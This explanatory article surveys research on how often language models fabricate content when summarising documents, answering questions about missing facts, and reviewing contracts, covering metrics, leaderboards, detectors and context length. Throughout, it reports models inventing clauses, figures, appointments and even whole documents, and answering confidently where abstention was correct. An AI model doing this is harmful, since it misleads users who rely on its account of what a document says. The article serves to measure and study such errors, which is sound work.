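# How often language models fabricate when they summarise and review documents, and why they quote contracts they never received

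## What counts as fabrication and how a rate is calculated

People often use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to summarise reports, find clauses in contracts and answer questions about patients' records. Sometimes the output contains a figure, name or quotation that appears nowhere in the document, worded as confidently as the correct sentences around it. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though they also use the word for other errors. It is hard to give a single rate for how often this happens. For medical summaries alone, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 30 studies with reported rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on the complexity of the task and the method of evaluation.

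A hypothetical example shows how misreading differs from fabrication. A tenant attaches a lease to a chat and asks a model for the termination clause. If clause 14 lets either party leave on sixty days' written notice and the model reports thirty days, this is a misreading, a statement that distorts something the source contains. If the lease has no termination clause and the model still answers that clause 14 lets either party leave on sixty days' notice, this is a fabrication, specific content that a model presents as coming from a source although nothing in the supplied material supports it. If the upload failed and the model received only the question but quotes clause 14 anyway, it has fabricated both the document and the clause. In the last two cases, the right reply is an abstention, a statement that the answer or the document is not available.

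All these wrong answers look alike to the tenant, and the model produces them by the same procedure. It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, then picks one and appends it. The MIT Press Reader's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* gives the example of "the tail that wags the", after which "dog" is very probable but not the only right continuation. The model can draw on the text in its context window, which has limited length and holds the instructions, the conversation and any attached documents. A lease in the window makes "sixty" more probable. Without one, the model answers the question about a termination clause from patterns learnt in training. Nothing in the basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the lease. Developers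 turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations, human preferences and rewards. Post-training also affects how readily the model abstains.

### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is agreement between an output and the supplied document, whether or not the document is true. If a typist put "sixty" in the lease where the parties had agreed on ninety, a summary that says "sixty" is faithful even though it misstates what they agreed. Conversely, a model may write that the lease obliges the landlord to protect the deposit, when the lease is silent and the obligation comes from statute. The duty is real, but attributing it to the lease is a fabrication.

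*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarisation might mark the reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general-knowledge questions might accept it as true. To resolve such disagreements, the paper proposes that researchers state, for every evaluation, what they treat as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source prevails when two conflict.

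Under the definitions above, a summary can be faithful to its source but false. In December 2024, Google's AI overview described a forthcoming film, *Encanto 2*, that did not exist, using details from a fan-fiction wiki. When the software developer Simon Willison called this a hallucination on his weblog, readers objected that the model had correctly summarised the page it received. Willison accepted the point about the model but still used the word for Google's system as a whole, which was making untrue statements about the world.

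The choice of criterion can greatly change the measured rate. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules for marking an answer against a short reference answer. The faithfulness rule flags an answer if the reference does not support every claim in it. The factual-correctness rule flags it only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. Only the faithfulness rule flags a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference. For 300 answers by the small model Mistral-7B, a human annotator using the correctness rule flagged 51%. GPT-5.4, acting as marker, flagged about 99% of the same answers under a faithfulness prompt and 59% under a correctness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54% and 52%, so the effect also depends on how the marker applies its instructions. Strict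 faithfulness to a one-line reference is the wrong test for these general-knowledge questions, but Valjakka and colleagues note that strict faithfulness is often the right test for summaries.

Measuring faithfulness also requires a rule for separating misreading from fabrication. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) provides a workable one. Doctors checked 100 summaries by GPT-4, a model from 2023, against the original notes, and classed an error as a hallucination only if the correct value was absent from the note. A summary that reported a positive result for an examination recorded as negative therefore counted as an inaccuracy, while one that mentioned rheumatology and neurology follow-up appointments that were not in the note counted as a hallucination. The doctors found inaccuracies in 10% of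 summaries and hallucinations in 42%.

The second figure, 42%, may overstate what a doctor would meet in practice. Of the 48 hallucinations that the reviewers sorted by type, 15 were words that GPT-4 had supplied where the hospital had blanked out text to protect patients' identities. As with the missing lease clause, the model filled a gap in the document with plausible text, but an ordinary clinical note would not have had these gaps.

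### What the rate divides by

A fabrication rate is the share of summaries, claims, questions or quotations that are fabricated or contain a fabrication, and the base used should be stated. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries of 20 claims each, and a checker finds 30 fabricated claims spread over 12 summaries. The rate is 12% if the base is summaries and 1.5% if the base is the 2,000 claims. A person deciding whether to trust a summary without opening the source needs the rate per summary.

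The per-claim rate does not determine the per-summary rate, because fabrications cluster. The same 30 fabricated claims could be in two summaries or spread across thirty, so the per-summary rate could be anywhere from 2% to 30% while the per-claim rate stays at 1.5%. If every claim carried an independent 1.5% risk, the expected share of summaries with at least one fabrication would be 1 − 0.985^20, or about 26%. At 40 claims per summary, the same calculation gives about 45%. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore have a much higher per-summary rate without being less reliable per claim.

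Two medical studies show how much a rate can depend on the unit being counted. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 consultation notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%, which matches the bottom of the range that Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite. This rate is per sentence, while the 42% in the emergency department, nearly thirty times higher, is per summary. If each of the 191 sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained a hallucination. The true share would be lower if some notes contained several, perhaps much lower, and the two tasks differed, so the match is partly luck. Still, most of the apparent gap between the studies could come from the difference in units.

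Studies also differ in what they count in the numerator. Asgari and colleagues counted 56 sentences with a wrong negation as hallucinations. These contradicted the consultation and would be misreadings under the definitions above. They classed 82 of the 191 hallucinations as fabricated, or 0.63% of all sentences.

### What happens to abstentions

When a test uses questions instead of summaries, a model can decline to answer, and the rate also depends on how those refusals are counted. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines one rate as wrong answers divided by all questions, and another as wrong answers divided by the questions the model answered. The second must be read alongside coverage, the share of questions the model answered. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get fully right, including abstentions.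 This estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

Two invented models, each facing 100 questions, show that the choice can reverse a ranking.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 20 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 15% | 20% |
| Wrong, of questions answered | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 27% | 100% |

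Model A is safer by the first measure but riskier by the second. Model B gives the most correct answers, but it does very badly by the last measure because it never abstains.

Caution affects published figures in the same way. *HalluScore* (2026) labels a cautious answer as no hallucination, so caution alone lowers a model's score. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7%. The rates differ only because Llama abstained in about 31% of its responses and Gemma in under 3%.

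Jackson and colleagues asked models 6,000 knowledge questions without giving them documents or search tools. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies to the 61% of questions it did not get right, so it hallucinated on about 49% of all questions, not four out of five. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22% of all questions. Haiku's rate was lower because it answered less often. Leaving out partly correct answers, about 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong.

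A fabrication rate alone can't show which model is better, whatever its base, because a model that always abstains fabricates nothing but is useless. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their combined index has a similar limitation. The index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 they tested.

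The rate is easier to calculate for absent-fact questions, which are about something the supplied documents do not contain, because any specific answer is fabricated. But the number of fabricated answers must still be divided by the number of absent-fact questions alone. If a test of 100 questions includes 20 of this kind and the model invents answers to 10 of them, it fabricates half the time when the fact is missing. Dividing by all 100 questions would give a misleadingly low rate of 10%.

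### Four ways of scoring

People or software must identify which claims lack support. Human annotation is the oldest and most expensive method. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check each sentence of every note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

A trained detector is a model built to judge whether a source supports a text. Vectara, a company that publishes a ranking of language models, has each model summarise a fixed set of articles and runs its detector on the summaries. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the percentage of articles with a flagged summary, so it includes any errors the detector makes.

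In the third method, a general-purpose language model acts as judge, following written instructions. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also from Vectara, describes a judge that uses examples of hallucinations marked by people. The jump from 59% to 99% in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment shows how much results can depend on the instructions.

The last method starts with facts and generates documents from them. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) fills a database with entities and facts, then uses templates to turn it into documents and questions. A program can then mark every answer without a human or a model as judge. The questions can also cover entities that appear in none of the documents. The documents probably lose some realism, since templates are tidier than real files.

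### The dispute over the word

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage the source did not support. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. These correspond roughly to misreading and fabrication. As models became able to answer questions from memory, people began using the word for false statements in general.

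In a passage that Willison quoted in September 2025, Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, wrote that the term hallucination "has become nearly worthless in the LLM discourse". He argued that it first described models making things up with no basis in any known source, and that people then began to use it for any error or imperfect summary. Research metrics support his view to some extent. Roig's broadest measure uses what he calls the colloquial business sense of the word, which covers any confidently wrong answer given when the right information was available, and he reports fabrication separately. Definitions of subtypes are also inconsistent. *HalluScore* defines a "faithfulness hallucination" as an answer that misinterprets the question, which has little to do with fidelity to a document. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025)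 lists such inconsistent definitions among the main obstacles to comparing models.

Other critics object to the metaphor itself. United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* says that "hallucination" wrongly implies a fault of perception in a system that perceives nothing. The MIT Press Reader says instead that everything a model writes is a hallucination, because the model never checks its words against the world. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit", meaning speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ban or replace the word "hallucination" now, and ask anyone who uses it to name the source of truth they are judging against.

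## Summaries of a document the model has

A model with the whole document in its context window can always write a faithful summary, if only by copying sentences from it, so missing material cannot be the reason it fabricates. Vectara's widely cited leaderboard measures how often models fabricate in such summaries.

### How the leaderboard works

Vectara uses a fixed prompt to ask each model for a concise, factual summary of an article, drawn only from the passage. The prompt includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary may be at most a fifth as long as the article. If the text is missing, unreadable or insufficient, the model can reply with a set sentence instead of a summary. Vectara's detector, HHEM, then scores each summary against its article.

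Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes an answer rate beside it. Without the answer rate, a model could look better by declining difficult articles. Suppose a model would fabricate in 10 of 100 summaries but declines 5 of those 10 articles. Its published rate falls from 10% to 5 in 95, or 5.3%. To limit this effect, Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

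Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) first used a set of about 1,000 articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail. The articles were short, with a median of about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. On 1 November 2023, the hallucination rate was 3.0% for GPT-4 and 3.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 1,000 articles, a rate of 3% has a sampling error of about plus or minus one percentage point, so the leaderboard could barely distinguish the two models. As models improved, more of them had similar scores near the top.

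In November 2025 Vectara introduced a set of more than 7,700 articles on ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance. About half are simple, such as a news article on panic attacks. The rest are complex, such as a reference manual explaining which pins on a chip determine how a device starts up.

| | First article set | Set introduced in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | More than 7,700 |
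| Length | Median about 217 words | 50 to 24,000 words |
| Low rates | GPT-4: 3.0% (November 2023) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 3.3% |
| Higher rates | Llama 2 13B: 5.9% (November 2023) | Gemini 3 Pro: 13.6%; GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1: all above 10% |

The rates in the right-hand column date from the launch, and developers have since replaced most of these models. According to DEV.co's description of the project, *hallucination leaderboard*, Vectara last updated the leaderboard in May 2026 and uses version 2.3 of its detector.

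Vectara changed the articles and the wording of the prompt, and it has also updated the detector since 2023, so the higher rates on the new set are not evidence that models got worse. Only scores from the same version of the leaderboard are comparable.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells the detector and a product that corrects hallucinations. Its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement.

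### Kinds of error

A single score per summary does not reveal what went wrong. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, mark the exact words in each summary that the passage did not support. The summaries came from ten models on Vectara's first board. Their examples include these errors:

| Error | Passage | Summary |
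|---|---|---|
| Added detail | 77,984 cases confirmed by 22 February 2020 | 77,984 confirmed cases "of the disease" |
| Swapped or merged entity | "Hourglass" is a song by the duo Disclosure. *Hourglass* is an album by James Taylor | Disclosure's song is on Taylor's album |
| Changed number | Sheryl Lee completed the *Twin Peaks* revival in 2016, and it came out in 2017 | Lee reprised the role in 2017 |
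| Invented cause | I ate a lot for lunch | Overeating causes obesity |
| Dropped qualifier | The Earth was believed flat | The Earth was flat |

Models wrote the first three summaries, and the last two are examples that Bao and colleagues give with their definitions. The added detail and the invented cause are fabrications, while the changed date and the dropped qualifier are misreadings. The "Hourglass" error is harder to classify, because the passage supports both halves of the sentence and only the link between them is invented. That passage was also one of the texts on the first board that joined facts about unrelated people or works to trick models, so some of that board's errors came from material that few users would supply.

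Most of these errors are small, but a small change can matter a great deal in a contract. If a summary shortens "The landlord may end the lease if rent is two months late" to "The landlord may end the lease", it describes a different agreement, even though every word comes from the source.

In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, a model reported an error that was not in the document, which is especially relevant to people who ask a model to review a document for mistakes. The passage described the drummer Brad Wilk of Rage Against the Machine, then added that Rage is a German heavy metal band. Both statements are true, because Rage is a separate band, but Mistral-7B confused the two and wrote that the passage was incorrect.

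### How accurate the detectors are

Bao and colleagues sorted unsupported text into three groups. "Benign" text is absent from the passage, but general knowledge or sound reasoning supports it and a reader would probably accept it. "Unwanted" text is clearly hallucinated and has no such support. "Questionable" text, such as "almost three hours" for a delay of two hours and 45 minutes, may or may not count as a hallucination.

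Even specialists found these judgements difficult. Before a round of discussion, their agreement was sometimes as low as 0, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. After the discussion, it was 0.75 when they chose between faithful and unwanted, and 0.58 when questionable text was a third category and benign text counted as faithful.

Automatic detectors did much worse. Bao and colleagues measured their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful summaries it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo acting as judge, scored 58%, and the open version of Vectara's detector scored 51%.

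The detectors would score higher on ordinary summaries. To save the annotators' time, Bao and colleagues chose passages on which popular detectors had disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. When two detectors disagree, one of them is wrong, so this selection lowers their average score. It also makes the models appear to hallucinate more often. GPT-4o had unwanted hallucinations in 39% of these summaries, but that figure applies only to passages chosen for their difficulty.

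In 2025 Manveer Tamber and colleagues, several of them also at Vectara, compared detectors on FaithBench and three other collections of human-marked summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that the open version of Vectara's detector averaged 66% balanced accuracy when it judged whole summaries. GPT-4o, the best judge they tested without examples, averaged 77%. Vectara's detector did better than several larger systems, although it has only 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

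FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, shows a language model other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people found in them, before it judges a new one. On FaithBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini to 84%, from 69% with the better of two standard prompts. The judge caught 322 of 396 summaries labelled unwanted and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. The test left out summaries labelled benign or questionable. When these were counted as hallucinations, accuracy fell to 78%. The method also needs people to mark several summaries of every article first, so it cannot check summaries of a new document.

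Balanced accuracy does not show whether a detector makes published rates too high or too low. That depends on how often it misses a hallucination and how often it raises a false alarm. If *t* is the true share of hallucinated summaries, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

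Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries. With FaithJudge's results on FaithBench, *s* is 81% and *f* is 13%, so the measured rate would be about 17%, and most of the flagged summaries would be faithful. A detector that flags too few summaries makes the measured rate too low. In March 2026 figures, Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists a Vectara detector that raised no false alarms but caught only 26.9% of the hallucinated answers. With that detector, the same model's measured rate would be 1.3%.

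Neither result can correct the leaderboard, because the articles and the detector version may differ. But the calculation shows that a published rate of 3% or 13% could be well below or above the true rate.

The detector's errors would not change the rankings if they were the same for every model, but the evidence on this is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that the order of models on FaithBench broadly matched Vectara's board. Tamber and colleagues, counting every type of hallucination, found that 16 of the 45 possible pairs among ten models were in the opposite order. A random ranking would reverse about 22 pairs, and FaithJudge reversed six. The articles may explain part of the mismatch, since FaithBench uses only a small and difficult portion of Vectara's first set.

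The measured rate of fabrication also depends on which model judges the responses. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by o3-mini, which included summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 of them (6%), o3-mini itself flagged 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94 (18%).

### Errors in the human labels

All these accuracy figures depend on human labels being correct. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, checked this on two older collections of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported text, quote the first example found and give a reason. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

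When the two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%. On SummEval, the estimated gains were about four points for Gemini and two for GPT-5 Mini.

The design favoured the models in several ways. The reviewers, who were two of the paper's authors, saw the models' reasons before they decided, and a confident explanation with a quotation is persuasive. If they could not agree, the label was settled by a vote that included both models' original predictions. Nobody rechecked the summaries where the models agreed with the old label, so any error they shared remained. The exact gains are therefore doubtful, though the number of reversals is good evidence that the original annotators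 missed real errors.

"Underestimate" in the title refers to the models' skill at detecting hallucinations. Correcting the labels raised the share of summaries marked as hallucinated from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval. Careless human checking can therefore make a detector look worse than it is and a summariser look better.

### True details that the source lacks

Many disputed cases involve statements that are true but missing from the document, and the boundary between benign and unwanted additions is unclear even within one set of annotations. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, a passage names the director and writers of *Finding Dory* without saying what it is, and the summary calls it a film. The annotators marked this as benign. But they marked "cases of the disease" as unwanted, although most readers would recognise the figures from China in February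 2020 as Covid-19 cases.

The tests treat such additions differently. Vectara's prompt forbids outside knowledge, and its detector compares the summary only with the passage, so a true addition can count as a hallucination. Bao and colleagues report rates with and without benign text. On their difficult passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of summaries and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 52%. When benign and questionable text also counted, Claude's rate rose to 84% and Gemini's to 66%. Claude's rate rose more largely because it added more benign text.

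Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, argue that checking a summary only against its source is unfair to human writers, because people usually add outside facts on purpose to give context, while a model's additions are more often fabricated. They compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and checked individual claims against outside sources. Human summaries scored higher on average under all four checking methods, by 0.04 to 0.13.

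When checked against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average in only one of the five collections, SciNews, which consists of science writing for general readers. SciNews was also the only collection whose instructions invited explanations of technical terms, while the instructions for the other four forbade information from outside the source.

A summary of a research paper for the public may need to add background, like what a protein does, but a summary of a contract, such as the lease, should not add rules from outside the contract, even true ones. Checking the summary against outside sources would miss this error whenever the added rule was real. It also cannot confirm the details of a private contract, because no public source describes them.

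### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which usually helps with mathematics and programming. On Vectara's newer leaderboard, several leading reasoning models did worse than simpler models. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was about four times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, but the two differ in much more than reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a closer comparison, because DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, on V3, a general model. Vectara found that R1 hallucinated more than V3.

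Other measurements do not show reasoning models doing worse. On Tamber and colleagues' leaderboard, which uses human-marked examples, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall rate of flagged responses among the 12 models listed, 7.6%, and o3-mini, also a reasoning model, came fourth. Much of Gemini's lead came from answering questions and describing businesses. On the 222 summaries alone, the judge flagged 32 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model. It flagged 37 from o3-mini and 44 from GPT-4o, also not a reasoning model. These numbers are small and o3-mini was also the judge, but there is no sign in them that reasoning models summarise less faithfully.

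Reasoning models may simply draw more conclusions. In one example from Bao and colleagues, a passage gives the share of minority students at the University of Mississippi and the number of countries its international students come from, and the summary concludes that the student body is diverse. Bao and colleagues class this as benign because the figures support the conclusion, but it breaks Vectara's rule against inference. A model that connects facts like this could get a high hallucination rate on the leaderboard without inventing a name or number.

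This is plausible but unproven. Vectara gives one score per summary, which does not distinguish a reasonable inference from an invented fact. To settle the question, annotators would need to mark the errors that reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model make on the same long articles. Until then, the leaderboard shows only that several reasoning models added more flagged material despite instructions not to infer.

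Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step or to correct their own drafts, but human summaries were still more faithful and contained more useful information.

### Length and subject

Vectara found that rates on its newer set generally rose with the length of the article. Some of this increase may come from the prompt, which allows up to 60 words for a summary of a 300-word article and up to 2,000 words for a 10,000-word one. Longer summaries contain more claims, so the rate per summary could rise even if the risk per claim stayed the same.

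Bao and colleagues tested models on difficult passages, few of them longer than 400 words, and found that some models hallucinated more when the passage was shorter. In the cases they examined, the models had often added information that was not in the source. A model asked to summarise two sentences has little to condense, and padding is an easy way to produce something that reads like a summary. This finding is compatible with Vectara's, because Vectara's set includes far longer articles and Bao and colleagues chose their passages for difficulty.

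Vectara consistently found higher rates on complex articles than on simple ones. Rates also varied by subject, in similar ways across models. The form of the source can matter even more than its difficulty. On Tamber and colleagues' leaderboard, Llama 3.1 8B had 19 of 150 news summaries flagged, but 77 of 150 descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 14 news summaries flagged and only 6 business descriptions. A rate measured on news articles is therefore a poor guide to how a given model will handle forms or database records.

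The 2026 comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues covers a wider range of material, including very long documents, groups of documents, video and other multimedia sources, and European Union law in 24 languages. Volunteers and paid reviewers often prefer fluent writing, so the researchers had crowd workers rate faithfulness separately from style. The workers didn't know who had written each summary. Overall, they ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and information content, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on coherence.

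No model was consistently best across the five collections. In the legal texts, factual accuracy also varied by language, broadly in line with how much training material each language has. An organisation choosing a model to summarise Maltese legislation would therefore learn little from the model's score on English news and would do better to test the model on a sample of the organisation's own documents.

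## Questions about missing facts and reviews of many documents

A model summarising a document in its context window has all the material it needs, but a question about the document may have no answer there. Similarly, if a model is asked to find a particular clause or list a report's errors, the clause or errors may not exist. In these cases any specific answer is wrong, and the model should decline to answer or return an empty list.

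### Two kinds of absent-fact question

In March 2026, Roig published a test that asked models about facts missing from the documents they were given. It covered 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used 172 billion tokens, almost all of them document text used as input. Roig's method, RIKER, generates the documents from a database, so a program can check which facts are missing from them.

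The absent-fact questions ask either about an entity that appears nowhere in the documents or about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out. With a set of leases, the first kind might ask for the rent on a flat that none of the leases covers, and the second for the pet deposit in a lease that never mentions pets. The second kind looks harder, because the right lease is there and other leases may contain pet deposits that could be mistaken for the answer. Roig gives one fabrication rate for both kinds together, so the results do not show whether it is harder.

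| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 35 | 26 | 11 |
| Lowest fabrication rate | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) |
| Highest fabrication rate | 78.27% (Granite 4.0 H Tiny) | 85.76% (Granite 4.0 H Tiny) | 69.53% (GLM 4.6) |
| Models below 10% | 7 | 5 | 0 |

At 32,000 tokens, or roughly 55 pages, most of the other leading models had rates of 5% to 7%. The median model fabricated an answer to about a quarter of the questions about facts missing from the documents. These are best-case figures, because Roig took each model's lowest rate across several settings and types of hardware. GLM 4.5's rate was 1.19% at its most favourable setting, but between 1.6% and 1.9% at a common default.

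### The effect of length

Among the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median increase in fabrication was about four percentage points. Roig's summary says that fabrication nearly triples between these lengths, which is true of GLM 4.5, the best model, but not of models in general. MiniMax M2's rate rose only from 6.6% to 7.2%, while GLM 4.5 Air's rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. Seven models fabricated less at the longer length, though several of these were weak models that also became worse at finding facts that were present.

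All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than they had at 32,000, the shortest length, and none stayed below 10%. Seven models had been below 10% at 32,000 tokens, but five of them, including GLM 4.5, were left out of the longer test because they did not support such long inputs. This makes the result weaker evidence about the best models.

GLM 4.6's fabrication rate was 7% at 32,000 tokens, 14% at 128,000 and 70% at 200,000, a length it officially supports. A company that chose the model after testing it only on short files would not have known how often it fabricates when given several hundred pages. The cause of the increase is less clear, because Roig's longer inputs also contain more documents, which gives the model both more text to search and more similar records that it could mistake for the missing one.

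### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how a model picks each token from the probabilities it has computed. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. Roig ran every model at 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, eight times each, and compared the results for 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of combinations but the lowest fabrication rate in only 47%. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, although zero is commonly recommended for factual work.

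The counts do not support that conclusion. Each combination was tested at temperature zero and at three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference and all four settings were equally noisy, one of the higher three would have the lowest fabrication rate about 75% of the time. This happened 53% of the time. Some models also fabricated more as temperature rose. On one type of hardware, DeepSeek V3.1's rate went from 6.4% to 8.4%. The safest reading is that temperature has a small effect that varies by model, and that the choice of model matters far more.

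Roig has stronger evidence for a different problem at temperature zero. With long inputs, some models repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses to 128,000-token inputs at temperature zero, and in 2% at 1.0. Once the most probable next token continues the repetition, a model that always picks that token keeps repeating itself. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore do little to prevent fabrication and may cause some responses to fail entirely.

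### Finding facts and inventing them

Roig also asked questions whose answers were in a single document. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91.5% of these correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90.2%, so the two models would score almost the same on a test with only answerable questions. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of the questions about facts that weren't in the documents, and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.5%.

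A model can be good at answering questions when the documents contain the answer and bad at recognising when they don't, because answerable questions never require it to abstain. A procedure that always returned the closest match in the documents would get every answerable question right and every question about an absent fact wrong. It would find the rent in a lease that states it, but if asked for the pet deposit in a lease that has none, it would return the security deposit or the pet deposit from another lease. To do well on both kinds of question, a model must also recognise when the closest match is not an answer, which is a separate and harder task.

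Roig (2026) reported this difference in an earlier test of 33 models, in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. In the larger study, model size did not explain the difference well. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion. The four GLM models ranged from 1% to 16%. Roig infers that training matters more than size. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models and did not vary their training, so it cannot show which part of the training is responsible.

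### Other results from 2026

Roig works for a company, Kamiwaza AI, and did not test closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which users can reach only through a developer's service. All the documents were in English and written from templates. Other tests published in 2026 cover more models and more kinds of material, and their results differ widely.

The most reassuring result comes from *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which collected 5,760 responses from five models to questions about facts missing from the text, using different prompt formats and context lengths. None of the responses contained an invented answer. The study also asked questions that assumed something false, such as a wrong value for a fact in the text. Models seldom agreed with the error, and the highest rate for any combination of model, format and length was 8.3% (5 of 60 responses). All five models refused these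 questions much more often as the text approached the model's maximum input length. In Roig's study, by contrast, longer inputs usually led to more fabrication.

The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, and any of these could explain the gap. Roig's documents may contain more near-matches, which make a wrong answer more likely. Running both sets of questions on the same models would show how much of the gap comes from the questions. A rate of zero on one set of questions about missing facts does not guarantee a low rate on another.

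The required format of the answer may matter too. Businesses often have a model fill in a form that another program then processes, and some forms have no option for "not stated". *PhantomFill* (2026) gives models forms with fields that they have no way to answer. It covers nine open-weight models and four closed ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and measures three things separately:

- how often a model invents a value when the form demands one
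- how often it uses a way out when the form offers one
- how often it breaks the required format instead of filling in the form

Breaking the format to abstain is honest, but the receiving program can't distinguish it from a technical failure. If a form has no place for an abstention, the fabrication rate partly reflects the form's design.

### Clauses that are not in the contract

Research on contract review tests closed models on real documents, often using the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a collection of 510 commercial contracts. Law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked where each contract contains any of 41 types of clause, such as a limit on liability or a ban on competing. Most contracts lack most of these clauses, and in the test set the correct answer to about 70% of the questions is that there is no such clause.

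*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models the full text of each test contract and asked them to copy out the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". The paper reports how often each model gave that reply when the contract contained a relevant clause. It does not report how often each model produced a clause when there was none, but its other scores are enough to estimate that rate.

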